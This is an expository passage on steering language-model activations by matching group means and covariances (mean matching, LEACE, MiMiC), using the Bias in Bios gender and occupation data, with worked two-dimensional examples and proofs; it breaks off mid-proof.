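# Steering language models by aligning activation distributions, and its side effects on correlated attributes

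## Activations, concepts and the biographies dataset

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. In *Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2024) steered a Llama 3 model so that its activations for men's biographies resembled those for women's. In one result, the steering changed an assistant professor, Kyle Thompson, from "he" to "she", as intended, but also changed the subject taught from marketing to early childhood education.

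The tool applies an affine map (one matrix multiplication and the addition of one fixed vector) at a single layer of the model, for every token the model writes.

### From text to vectors and back

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. By the middle of the stack, the vector at "teaches" therefore also depends on who is teaching and where. The vector at a given layer is called an activation, or in many papers a "representation". The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues intervened at layer 16 because that layer gave promising results in changing pronouns in preliminary trials.

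The last activation, $h$, determines the next word. The model multiplies it by a matrix $E$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary and adds a vector $b$, which yields a score for every token: $z = Eh + b$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

If "he" scores 2, "she" scores 1 and everything else scores far lower, "he" gets a probability of 73% and "she" 27%. The model draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

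Adding a vector $v$ to $h$ changes the scores by $Ev$ whatever the sentence was, which is why the same vector can work across sentences. If $v$ raises the score of "she" by 2 and leaves the score of "he" unchanged, the odds above reverse. But $Ev$ has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, so adding $v$ also changes the scores of "education" and "marketing". The effect of adding a vector at layer 16 is harder to predict, because sixteen more layers of nonlinear processing follow before the model computes the scores.

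Comparing groups of texts requires one vector per text, and papers compute it differently. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024), which derived the map used on Kyle Thompson, took the activation at the last token for GPT-2 and Llama 2. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a biography.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept such as gender corresponds to a direction in this space is older than today's models. According to *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025), Mikolov and colleagues observed in 2013 that, with word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". The vector from "man" to "woman" is then roughly the same as the vector from "king" to "queen", and gender is a displacement that one can add to any word's vector.

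Researchers now call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a simple formal version, in which an activation is a sum of one vector per concept present:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

If that were exactly true, steering would only require subtracting the vector for "male" and adding the vector for "female". The terms for marketing and Kansas would stay the same.

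There are decent reasons to expect models to store many features roughly as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that networks are built largely from affine maps, which handle straight directions with little distortion, and that the rescaling of activations between layers favours features stored as directions over features stored as lengths. It also lists counter-evidence (features that share a direction, features spread along curved surfaces). It concludes that many features are approximately linear over a useful range, but that the strong claim that all features are clean and separate directions is almost certainly false for transformer language models. Other papers doubt that there is a single claim to test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses, and *A Survey on the Linear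 Representation Hypothesis* (2026) holds that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a given model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. The dataset matters a good deal for gender steering, because "the gender direction" in practice means the difference between two particular sets of biographies.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers usually test whether a model encodes a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares it with a threshold. Singh and colleagues used a slightly larger probe, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. It identified the gender of a biography's subject with 96.8% accuracy on texts held out from training.

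High accuracy does not show which cue the probe relies on. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from biographies and balanced the sample so that each of 21 occupations had as many women as men. Classifiers they trained on the remaining text still predicted gender correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, against 50% for chance, and words like "husband" and "mother" were among the most predictive. Without that balancing, occupation is also a cue, so a gender probe may partly detect occupation.

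A probe also does not establish that the model uses what the probe finds. This literature has long distinguished between encoding a concept and using it. *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) cites earlier work that found no meaningful correlation between removing group information from activations and fair behaviour in the classifiers built on top of them. A failed probe, in turn, is only weak evidence that a concept is absent. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) notes that a nonlinear probe can readily recover gender after a method has hidden it from every linear probe.

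The direction that detects a concept can differ from the direction that adds it, so steering with a probe can also change other concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" contributes (1, 0) to a two-number activation and "happy" contributes (1, 1). The probe vector (1, −1) detects cats perfectly, because its dot product with the cat vector is 1 and with the happy vector is 0. But (1, −1) equals twice the cat vector minus the happy vector, so adding it to make a text more about cats also makes the text less happy.

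### The mean and covariance of a cloud

The methods in question avoid probe directions and work from summary statistics of the two groups. Imagine activations of two numbers only, so that each biography is a dot on a sheet of paper, red for men and blue for women. The red dots form a cloud. Its mean is its centre, the average of the dots. Its covariance describes its shape: how far the dots spread horizontally, how far vertically, and whether the two go together. With a horizontal variance of 4, a vertical variance of 1 and a covariance of 1.5 between them, the cloud is an ellipse about twice as wide as it is high, leaning up to the right. In symbols, for the activations $H_c$ of group $c$,

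$$\mu_c = \mathbb{E}[H_c], \qquad \Sigma_c = \mathbb{E}[H_c H_c^\top] - \mu_c \mu_c^\top .$$

Suppose the blue ellipse is centred elsewhere and tilts up to the left. Mean matching slides the red cloud across until the centres coincide, but the ellipses still cross like an X, and a curved boundary could still separate many red dots from blue ones. Mean-and-covariance matching, called MiMiC, also stretches the red cloud so that the shapes agree. With 4,096 numbers per activation instead of two, the mean has 4,096 entries and the covariance has about 8.4 million distinct ones, so the covariance takes far more text to estimate.

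Singh and colleagues compared Llama 2's activations for 2,000 real biographies of men and 2,000 of women, pair by pair, and found that activations were more similar for two people of the same gender than for two people of opposite genders.

### Steering and erasure

Concept erasure uses the same statistics to change activations so that the concept can't be read from them. The best-known linear method, LEACE, shifts both groups of activations so that their means equal the overall mean. No linear probe can then predict the concept better than a classifier that ignores the activation. Steering also makes the two means equal, but it moves only the source group, so the shared mean is that of the target group the user chose.

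When steering a model away from toxicity, it matters where the activations are moved. Singh and colleagues observe that removing the difference between a model's activations for toxic and harmless text does not by itself make the model harmless. The model may still write toxic text, possibly more than before, because its activations no longer distinguish the two. Getting non-toxic output requires moving the toxic activations towards the harmless ones.

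Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, edited the vectors of whole biographies to change or remove gender, converted them back into text with a separately trained model, and asked human annotators for the gender of the person described. When the vectors of women's biographies were matched to the mean and covariance of men's, annotators read 82% of the resulting texts as male. When gender was erased instead, they read 66% as male, 26% as female and only 8% as unclear. English biographies can hardly do without pronouns, and the text-writing model apparently fell back on "he".

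### Bias in Bios

Nearly all the gender results come from one dataset, which De-Arteaga and colleagues built to study bias in automated recruiting. They searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dating from 2014 to 2018, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 English biographies with a median length of 72 tokens. They took the occupation label from the opening sentence and the gender label from the pronouns, since people usually write such biographies in the third person. The gender label is binary, a simplification that they acknowledge leaves some people out.

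Other researchers have to collect the texts again from the web, so the totals differ a little between papers. The version of Eshuijs and colleagues has 393,423 biographies, 46% of them of women. The shares within occupations vary far more, as a selection from their counts shows:

| Occupation | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 3,689 | 289 | 93% |
| Nurse | 17,236 | 1,735 | 91% |
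| Paralegal | 1,499 | 268 | 85% |
| Teacher | 9,768 | 6,428 | 60% |
| Physician | 19,579 | 18,986 | 51% |
| Professor | 53,290 | 64,820 | 45% |
| Attorney | 12,494 | 20,113 | 38% |
| Software engineer | 1,089 | 5,817 | 16% |
| Surgeon | 1,972 | 11,301 | 15% |
| Rapper | 136 | 1,271 | 10% |

Professors make up 30% of the dataset, and Simai and colleagues report the same share for their processed split. Because professors are fairly evenly divided between men and women, the overall link between gender and occupation is weaker than the most skewed occupations in the table suggest. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that gender can be guessed from occupation alone with 62% accuracy. Always guessing "male" would be right about 54% of the time. Without professors, the accuracy of guessing from occupation would be about 66%, based on the counts from Eshuijs and colleagues.

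This mixture made the dataset useful well beyond recruiting. Each text is labelled with a gender and an occupation, which are correlated but not interchangeable, and even the most gender-imbalanced occupations include at least a hundred people of the rarer gender. A researcher can therefore change gender in the activations and check, on the same texts, whether occupation can still be recovered from them. Simai and colleagues count the dataset among the standard benchmarks for concept erasure, and *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies it to image generators.

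In the original study, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the remaining gender words in each biography. Occupation classifiers then changed their prediction for between 4.6% and 12.2% of people, depending on how the classifier represented the text. The study distinguishes this test from asking what the classifier would predict if the person were of the other gender, which would require changing everything else that goes with gender, including occupation in these data. Steering has the same difficulty, because fitting a map to the difference between men's and women's biographies does not specify which of these two changes the user wants.

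The labels are also coarse where steering experiments most need detail. De-Arteaga and colleagues put professors of economics and every other subject into a single class, "professor", and Snæbjarnarson and colleagues fitted their map on professors' biographies. The occupation label therefore stays the same when Kyle Thompson moves from marketing to early childhood education.

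## Steering by matching the means of two groups

The simplest way to steer between two groups of texts uses only their means. To move a model from men's biographies towards women's, one runs it on a sample of each, records one activation per biography at the chosen layer, and averages the activations within each group. Subtracting the average of the source group (men) from the average of the target group (women) gives the mean difference:

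$$\delta = \mu_t - \mu_s$$

Steering then means adding $\delta$ to the source group's activations. The method needs one pass through the model per biography and no training.

Suppose the two clouds from the previous section are mirror images, both with variances of 4 and 1, but with a covariance of 1.5 for men and −1.5 for women. If the men's centre is at (1, 1) and the women's is at (4, 5), then $\delta$ = (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Every man's biography moves by $\delta$, so one at (3, 2) moves to (6, 6), and the men's centre moves to (4, 5).

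In the formal definition, only the source group moves. Adding $\delta$ to every activation would also move the women's centre, from (4, 5) to (7, 9), and leave the gap between the groups unchanged. Activations have no group labels when the model runs, so the user needs a rule for when to add $\delta$. For classification, Singh and colleagues shifted the activations that a probe assigned to the source group. For toxicity, they shifted an activation when it was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless mean, which worked better than using a classifier.

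### Steering vectors from pairs of prompts

Mean matching grew out of Activation Addition, a cruder method that needs only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added it to a new prompt's activations at the same layer. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

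A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector because the prompts differ in more than the intended property. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the activation differences over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, which matched the target behaviour in one prompt and the opposite behaviour in the other. The researchers added the averaged vector at every token after the user's prompt.

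The average of the pairwise differences equals the difference between the two averages, so this contrastive vector is also a mean difference. The topic of a question cancels because it appears in both halves of the pair. Biographies of men and women do not come in such pairs, so the gender vector $\delta$ contains everything that differs between the two sets on average, including occupation. Mean differences remain a standard baseline in 2026, but *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) warns that they can carry differences in topic, style or length into the output.

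Contrastive steering also does not specify what multiplier to apply to the steering vector. Panickssery and colleagues limited the multiplier's range because large values degraded the generated text. Mean matching uses a multiplier of 1, the only value that makes the two means equal.

### Equal means and linear classifiers

When two groups have equal mean activations, no linear probe can predict the group better than a classifier that gives every text the same score. A linear probe gives each activation $x$ the score $w^\top x + c$, and its loss is a penalty that depends on the score and the true group. With two groups of equal size and the usual logarithmic loss, the best constant prediction is 50%, which has an expected loss of 0.693. Activations are affinely guarded against a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

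Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when the groups have the same mean. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. A linear classifier's expected loss is therefore at least what it would be if each activation were replaced by its group's mean. If the means are equal, this replacement would put all activations at the same point, so the classifier could only give a constant answer.

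For the other direction, take logistic regression and start from the best constant answer. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights $w$ is

$$-p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $p$ is the share of texts in group 1. Unless the means are equal, a small step along their difference lowers the loss. The quantity $p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$ is also the covariance between the activation and the group label, which is why many papers state the condition as zero covariance.

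Here, "beats chance" refers to loss, not accuracy. If three men are at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and three women are at 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero, yet the rule "above zero means woman" is right for four of the six. Logistic regression fitted to the same six points has a weight of zero. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* about a measure of how well a score ranks the two groups. They add that the guarantee holds for the texts used to estimate the means, but not necessarily for new ones.

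The guarantee also applies only to the groups as a whole, not to their subgroups. Suppose that women in a dataset of nurses and surgeons are more often nurses, and that men and women have equal means within each occupation. The overall mean for each gender is then a weighted average of the nurse mean and the surgeon mean, with different weights for men and women. These means are equal only if the nurse mean equals the surgeon mean, in which case no linear classifier can tell the occupations apart. So if gender is guarded overall and occupation is still linearly readable, gender must be linearly readable within at least one of the occupations. He et al. proved this for any two associated yes-or-no attributes. In face photographs, they found this leakage within subgroups after erasure in all four image models they examined.

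### The smallest change that equalises the means

Many affine maps give the source group the target group's mean. One of them sends every man's activation to the women's mean, which erases all differences between the men's activations. To preserve as much of the original activations as possible, Singh and colleagues looked for the map with the smallest mean squared change.

Write the map as $AH + b$, where $H$ is a source activation. The source mean lands on the target mean only if $b = \mu_t - A\mu_s$. Substituting this gives the change that the map makes to one activation:

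$$(AH + b) - H = (A - I)(H - \mu_s) + \delta$$

Now square the length and take the average. The cross term vanishes because $H - \mu_s$ averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|AH + b - H\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big((A-I)\,\Sigma_s\,(A-I)^\top\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $A$. The second is an average squared length, so it is never negative, and it is zero when $A$ is the identity matrix $I$. Then $b = \delta$, so the best map is a pure translation by the mean difference. Singh and colleagues reached the same result with Lagrange multipliers, and this result helped justify a practice that was already common.

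In the example, the translation moves each man's point by a squared distance of 3² + 4² = 25. Sending every man's point to (4, 5) gives an average squared distance of 30, and the additional 5 is the total variance of the men's points.

The solution is unique if the source covariance has full rank. A covariance estimated from 2,000 biographies cannot have full rank when each activation has 4,096 numbers, so $A$ is unconstrained in directions along which the sampled activations do not vary. The possible maps all have the same effect on the sample but may have different effects on new texts. The plain translation seems the safest of them.

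"Smallest" refers to squared distance between activations, which weights every direction equally. The model's later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others, so the smallest change to the activations may not produce the smallest change to the text.

A separate argument for the mean difference does not rely on distance. The model's representation of "female" may not match the labels in the dataset. Suppose the model computes it as an unknown linear function of the activation, with weights $\beta$, and assume only that this function predicts the labels better than a constant would. In a 2023 blog post on differences in means, EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, proved that $\beta$ must then have a positive dot product with $\delta$, so adding $\delta$ always moves the function's output in the intended direction.

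No other direction has that guarantee. In the example, weights of (−1, 2) satisfy the assumption once suitably scaled, since their dot product with (3, 4) is 5. Adding (1, 0) lowers this readout by 1, even though the women's centre lies further to the right. The guarantee covers only linear readouts at the layer being steered.

### LEACE and the link to erasure

The erasure method LEACE moves both groups to a common mean. It is the affine map that does so with the least squared change when nobody supplies a label for the text at hand. As Belrose and colleagues originally wrote it, the map is

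$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all activations together, and the superscript $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse where one exists. The formula works from right to left:

1. Subtract the overall mean.
2. Multiply by $W$, which "whitens" the cloud by giving it a variance of 1 in every direction.
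3. Apply $P$, which keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies along the difference between the group means.
4. Undo the whitening with $W^{+}$, and subtract the result from $x$.

Later reprints change the notation. Singh and colleagues write $\Sigma^{1/2}$ for the whitening matrix. Reading this as the ordinary square root of the covariance gives a map that still equalises the means but generally changes the activations more than necessary.

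For two groups and an invertible covariance, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta .$$

LEACE therefore moves activations along $\delta$, just as mean matching does, but by an amount that depends on where each activation lies.

The two methods come closer still when labels are available. In a second post from 2023, on erasure with known labels, EleutherAI showed that the least-squares eraser for two equally large groups moves each of them half of $\delta$ towards the other. Mean matching makes the source group cover the whole distance. The three maps compare as follows in the running example, with as many men as women:

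| Map | Man at (3, 2) moves to | Both means land on | Mean squared change over both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean matching | (6, 6) | (4, 5) | 12.5 |
| Erasure with known labels | (4.5, 4) | (2.5, 3) | 6.25 |
| LEACE | (3.6, 2.8) | (2.5, 3) | 7.6 |

Erasure changes the activations less, but it leaves the men's activations halfway between the two groups, which is little use to someone who wants text about women. LEACE also removes one dimension from the activations, while mean matching removes none. In two dimensions, LEACE puts all activations on a single line, and with 4,096 numbers it leaves 4,095 dimensions.

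Many steering papers erase a concept more simply, by scaling the mean difference to a vector $s$ of length 1 and removing the activation's component along it: $h - (s^\top h)\,s$. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that this is LEACE when activations have an overall mean of zero ($\mathbb{E}[X] = 0$) and identity covariance ($\Sigma = I$), and also derived a map that switches one concept for another. Under those conditions, the simplified formula above becomes this projection. When activations don't meet them, the projection still equalises the means but can change activations more than necessary. In the example, its mean squared change is 23.5, three times that of LEACE.

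Most of that waste comes from ignoring the overall mean. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) object that such projections treat the zero vector as the point where a concept is absent, although typical activations often lie far from zero. In the example, the men's mean along $\delta$ is 1.4 and the women's is 6.4. Setting this component to zero puts a biography's activation beyond the men's mean, on the side away from the women's, rather than at a neutral point between them.

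Marshall and colleagues instead measure a concept's strength from the mean of one group, which adds a constant term to the map. Their edit sets the component along $\delta$ to the same chosen level for every text. At the women's average level, the man at (3, 2) moves to (4.8, 4.4). Mean matching moves him to (6, 6) because it keeps him 2 units further along $\delta$ than the average man. The fixed level gives more uniform control, but it removes the men's differences along $\delta$ and raises their mean squared change from 25 to 28.5. In tests on ten models, fixing the level controlled the behaviour more consistently than adding a vector. In another model, a recurrent one, the version with the constant term produced coherent text, while projection through zero produced nonsense.

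### What the translation leaves in place

After mean matching, the two clouds in the example share a centre, (4, 5), but the men's cloud slopes up to the right and the women's slopes up to the left. A nonlinear classifier can still guess gender by labelling a biography as a man's if its two numbers are both above or both below the centre's, and as a woman's otherwise. If the clouds are Gaussian, this rule is right 77% of the time. Singh and colleagues therefore also matched the covariances.

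They also examined whether biographies of the same gender still clustered. Mean matching removed the visible pattern from their chart of pairwise similarities. But when they looked at each biography's nearest neighbours, matching both means and covariances broke up the clusters more effectively than matching means alone.

Shifting activations by group can even add information about the group. EleutherAI warns that erasing a concept using known labels can make it easier for nonlinear models to extract, because the size and direction of the shift depend on the label. In its preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on data erased this way often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Mean matching also shifts by label, so the warning should apply to it too. The risk is probably smaller in a model whose weights stay fixed, since it can't learn to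 use the added information.

Results on the Bias in Bios dataset suggest that these leftovers matter in practice. Singh and colleagues trained occupation classifiers on the altered activations. For each occupation, they measured the gap between the shares of men and women classified correctly, then took the root mean square over all 28 occupations. For GPT-2, mean matching cut this gap from 0.168 to 0.094, and LEACE cut it to 0.093. For Llama 2, the gap fell only from 0.143 to 0.139 with mean matching and to 0.133 with LEACE. The two methods perform similarly, as expected from the condition they share. The remaining gap does not contradict the theorem, because it is measured within occupations, where the means for men and women may still differ.

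Belrose and colleagues found that a classifier can use the information that remains after erasure. When they applied LEACE to BERT, the gap of an existing occupation classifier fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158.

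## Steering by matching means and covariances

Mean matching leaves a difference in shape that nonlinear classifiers can use, so Singh and colleagues also required the steered source group to match the target group's covariance as well as its mean. They called the resulting map MiMiC, short for "Minimally Modified Counterfactuals".

### The optimisation problem and its solution

The map sends a source activation $H$ to $WH + b$. Among all the affine maps that meet both requirements, MiMiC is the one with the smallest mean squared change:

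$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|WH + b - H\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W\mu_s + b = \mu_t, \qquad W\Sigma_s W^\top = \Sigma_t .$$

The second condition takes this form because multiplying the activations by $W$ turns their covariance from $\Sigma_s$ into $W\Sigma_s W^\top$, while adding $b$ has no effect on it. If both covariances have full rank, the solution is

$$W = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_t - W\mu_s .$$

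The map is easier to read as $\mu_t + W(H - \mu_s)$. It takes an activation's deviation from the source mean, transforms it with $W$, and adds the result to the target mean.

The square root of a covariance matrix is the symmetric matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, that gives the covariance when multiplied by itself. With a single number per activation, it is the standard deviation, and $W$ is simply the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. With more numbers, the three factors of $W$ act on the men's deviations from right to left:

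1. $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ whitens the cloud.
2. The middle factor stretches this round cloud until its covariance is $\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}$, which is the target covariance between two copies of the source's square root.
3. The second $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ cancels those two copies and leaves $\Sigma_t$.

To check this in symbols, write $M$ for $\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}$. Since $W$ is symmetric,

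$$W\Sigma_s W = \Sigma_s^{-1/2} M^{1/2}\left(\Sigma_s^{-1/2}\Sigma_s\Sigma_s^{-1/2}\right) M^{1/2}\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2} = \Sigma_s^{-1/2} M\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2} = \Sigma_t .$$

### Three small examples

Suppose the men's activations have variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance, and the women's have variances of 1 and 1 and no covariance. Then

$$\Sigma_s = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma_t = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

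Here $W$ only rescales. A man's biography 2 units from the men's mean along the first axis ends up 1 unit from the women's mean along that axis, and its deviation along the second axis stays the same.

Now suppose the men's variances are 1 and 1 with no covariance, while the women's two numbers have a covariance of 0.6:

$$\Sigma_s = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma_t = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.32\\0.32&0.95\end{pmatrix}.$$

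A biography's value on one axis now affects where it lands on the other. A man's biography that is 1 unit above the men's mean on the first axis and at the mean on the second lands 0.95 above the women's mean on the first axis and 0.32 above it on the second. If the first axis measured how much a biography talks about research and the second how much it talks about teaching, the map would increase the teaching value of men's biographies that talk a lot about research, because the two topics go together in women's biographies. Mean matching cannot do this, since it moves every biography by the same vector.

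In the running example from the previous section (variances of 4 and 1, covariances of 1.5 for men and −1.5 for women), the formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1.25&-0.75\\-0.75&1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix halves deviations along the upward-sloping diagonal and doubles them along the downward-sloping one, so it turns one ellipse into the other without any rotation.

### Why the constraints do not settle the map

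Other maps also give the men the women's mean and covariance. The simplest in this example flips the vertical axis, since the two ellipses are mirror images. Another whitens the men's cloud and then multiplies it by $\Sigma_t^{1/2}$, which is probably the first recipe most people would try. The maps compare as follows, with the change averaged over the men only:

| Map | Man at (3, 2) moves to | Covariances match | Mean squared change |
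|---|---|---|---|
| Mean matching | (6, 6) | No | 25 |
| MiMiC | (5.75, 4.75) | Yes | 27 |
| Whiten, then multiply by $\Sigma_t^{1/2}$ | (5.31, 5.07) | Yes | 27.4 |
| Flip the vertical axis | (6, 4) | Yes | 29 |

Singh and colleagues remark at the end of their proof that the constraints alone determine $W$, which would make the least-change objective irrelevant. Their formula is right, but the table shows that this remark is wrong. *From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete proof. That paper addresses the tendency of vision-language models to describe objects that are not in the image, and uses the same map to move activations for false image descriptions towards those for correct ones.

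Their argument starts by expanding the mean squared change. For any $W$ that satisfies the covariance constraint, it equals

$$\|\delta\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_s) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_t) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(W\Sigma_s).$$

Only the last term depends on $W$. $\mathrm{tr}(W\Sigma_s)$ is the average dot product between an activation's deviation before the map and its deviation afterwards, so the map changes activations least when it keeps each deviation as close as possible to its original direction. In the running example, $\mathrm{tr}(W\Sigma_s)$ is 4 for MiMiC, and the total is 25 + 5 + 5 − 8 = 27.

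Every matrix $W$ that satisfies the constraint has the form $\Sigma_t^{1/2} Q\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. Choosing $Q = I$ gives the whitening recipe in the table. Zhao and colleagues then use a standard trace inequality to show that $\mathrm{tr}(W\Sigma_s)$ is at most the trace of $(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2})^{1/2}$. Exactly one $Q$ attains this bound, and it gives the symmetric formula for $W$.

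Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, give a shorter way to pick out the right map by noting that $W$ is the only positive definite matrix that satisfies the constraint. Such a matrix stretches or shrinks the cloud along perpendicular axes without flipping or rotating it as a whole.

### The same map as optimal transport

Singh and colleagues point out that Knott and Smith published the same formula in 1984 as the solution to a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. A transport plan pairs points of the source distribution with points of the target distribution, and the best plan in this problem minimizes the mean squared distance between paired points. Plans can be nonlinear and can split a point between several destinations.

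For two Gaussian distributions, however, MiMiC is the best plan. An affine map turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian, and a mean and covariance describe a Gaussian completely, so matching these two statistics makes the whole distributions coincide. No other plan gives a smaller average squared distance between paired points, because that average is always the expression above with $\mathrm{tr}(W\Sigma_s)$ replaced by the trace of the covariance between paired points, and the same upper bound applies to that trace. The average of 27 in the running example is therefore the squared Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, a standard measure of how far apart distributions are. The means contribute 25 and the covariances contribute 2.

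If the two covariances are equal, $W$ is the identity matrix and the map only adds $\delta$. Mean matching is therefore also an optimal transport map between two Gaussians with the same covariance, as *One Vector or Many?* (2026) notes. When the covariances differ, adding $\delta$ alone can move activations past the target group's region or leave them short of it. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows this on artificial data, then fits a separate map for each number in the activation. *SAKE* (2025) uses the full map for a purpose other than changing style or bias, applying it to the activation at a prompt's last token to change a fact that the model states.

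### What is lost when activations are not Gaussian

Among affine maps that match the means and covariances, MiMiC changes the activations least. The proof uses only means and covariances, so this result holds for distributions of any shape. However, distributions with equal means and covariances can still differ in other ways.

An extreme case with one number per activation shows how large the remaining difference can be. Suppose half of the men's activations are −1 and half are +1, while three quarters of the women's are 0, an eighth are −2 and an eighth are +2. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so MiMiC leaves every activation unchanged. A nonlinear classifier can still tell the groups apart without error, because no man's activation has the same value as any woman's.

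Real activations are probably somewhere between this case and a Gaussian. Zhao and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption on activations for 5,000 pairs of correct and false descriptions, within the low-dimensional subspaces where they fitted their maps. After whitening, the individual coordinates followed a Gaussian well in the middle but less well in the tails. The distances of whole activations from the mean deviated more from the Gaussian prediction. The pattern was the same in all three models. They concluded that the Gaussian is a compact approximation of these activations but misses some of their joint structure.

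Abdullaev and colleagues object more strongly to treating a group as one Gaussian. In two chat models, they found that activations for harmful instructions cluster by recognisable kinds of request. Activations for biographies seem likely to cluster too, since the biographies cover 28 occupations. If they do, a single covariance matrix combines the spread within clusters with the distances between them, and matching it does not ensure that each cluster of men's biographies is mapped onto the corresponding cluster of women's.

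Still, matching covariances can help in practice even when the Gaussian model is only approximate. In an ablation by Zhao and colleagues, it improved results further, though by less than matching the means did. The unsteered model mentioned an absent object in 51.4% of its image captions. Matching only the means within the chosen subspace reduced this to 32.0%, and matching the covariances as well reduced it to 29.2%.

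### Bias by neighbours

Singh and colleagues' second reason for matching covariances comes from research on word vectors. Early methods for removing gender bias defined a word's bias as its component along the direction from "she" to "he" and set that component to zero for words that should be neutral. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that the words remained grouped by gender. After such a correction, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

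Gonen and Goldberg proposed measuring a word's bias by its neighbours, as the percentage of stereotypically male or female words among the $k$ words closest to it. On one set of corrected vectors, this measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the words' original bias, compared with 0.74 before the correction. When they used an algorithm to sort the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without gender labels, the clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, down from 99.9% before the correction. They explain that removing one direction barely changes the distances between most pairs of words.

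Counts of nearest neighbours are hard to analyse mathematically, so Singh and colleagues defined an expected version based on average distances. Take two random men's activations, $H_s$ and $H_s'$, and one random woman's, $H_t$. The expected bias by neighbours is

$$\mathcal{B} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\|H_s - H_s'\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|H_s - H_t\|^2\,\Big| .$$

It is zero if men are, on average, as far from other men as they are from women.

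The proof that MiMiC makes it zero takes only a few lines. For any two independent random vectors $X$ and $Y$, the cross terms average out and

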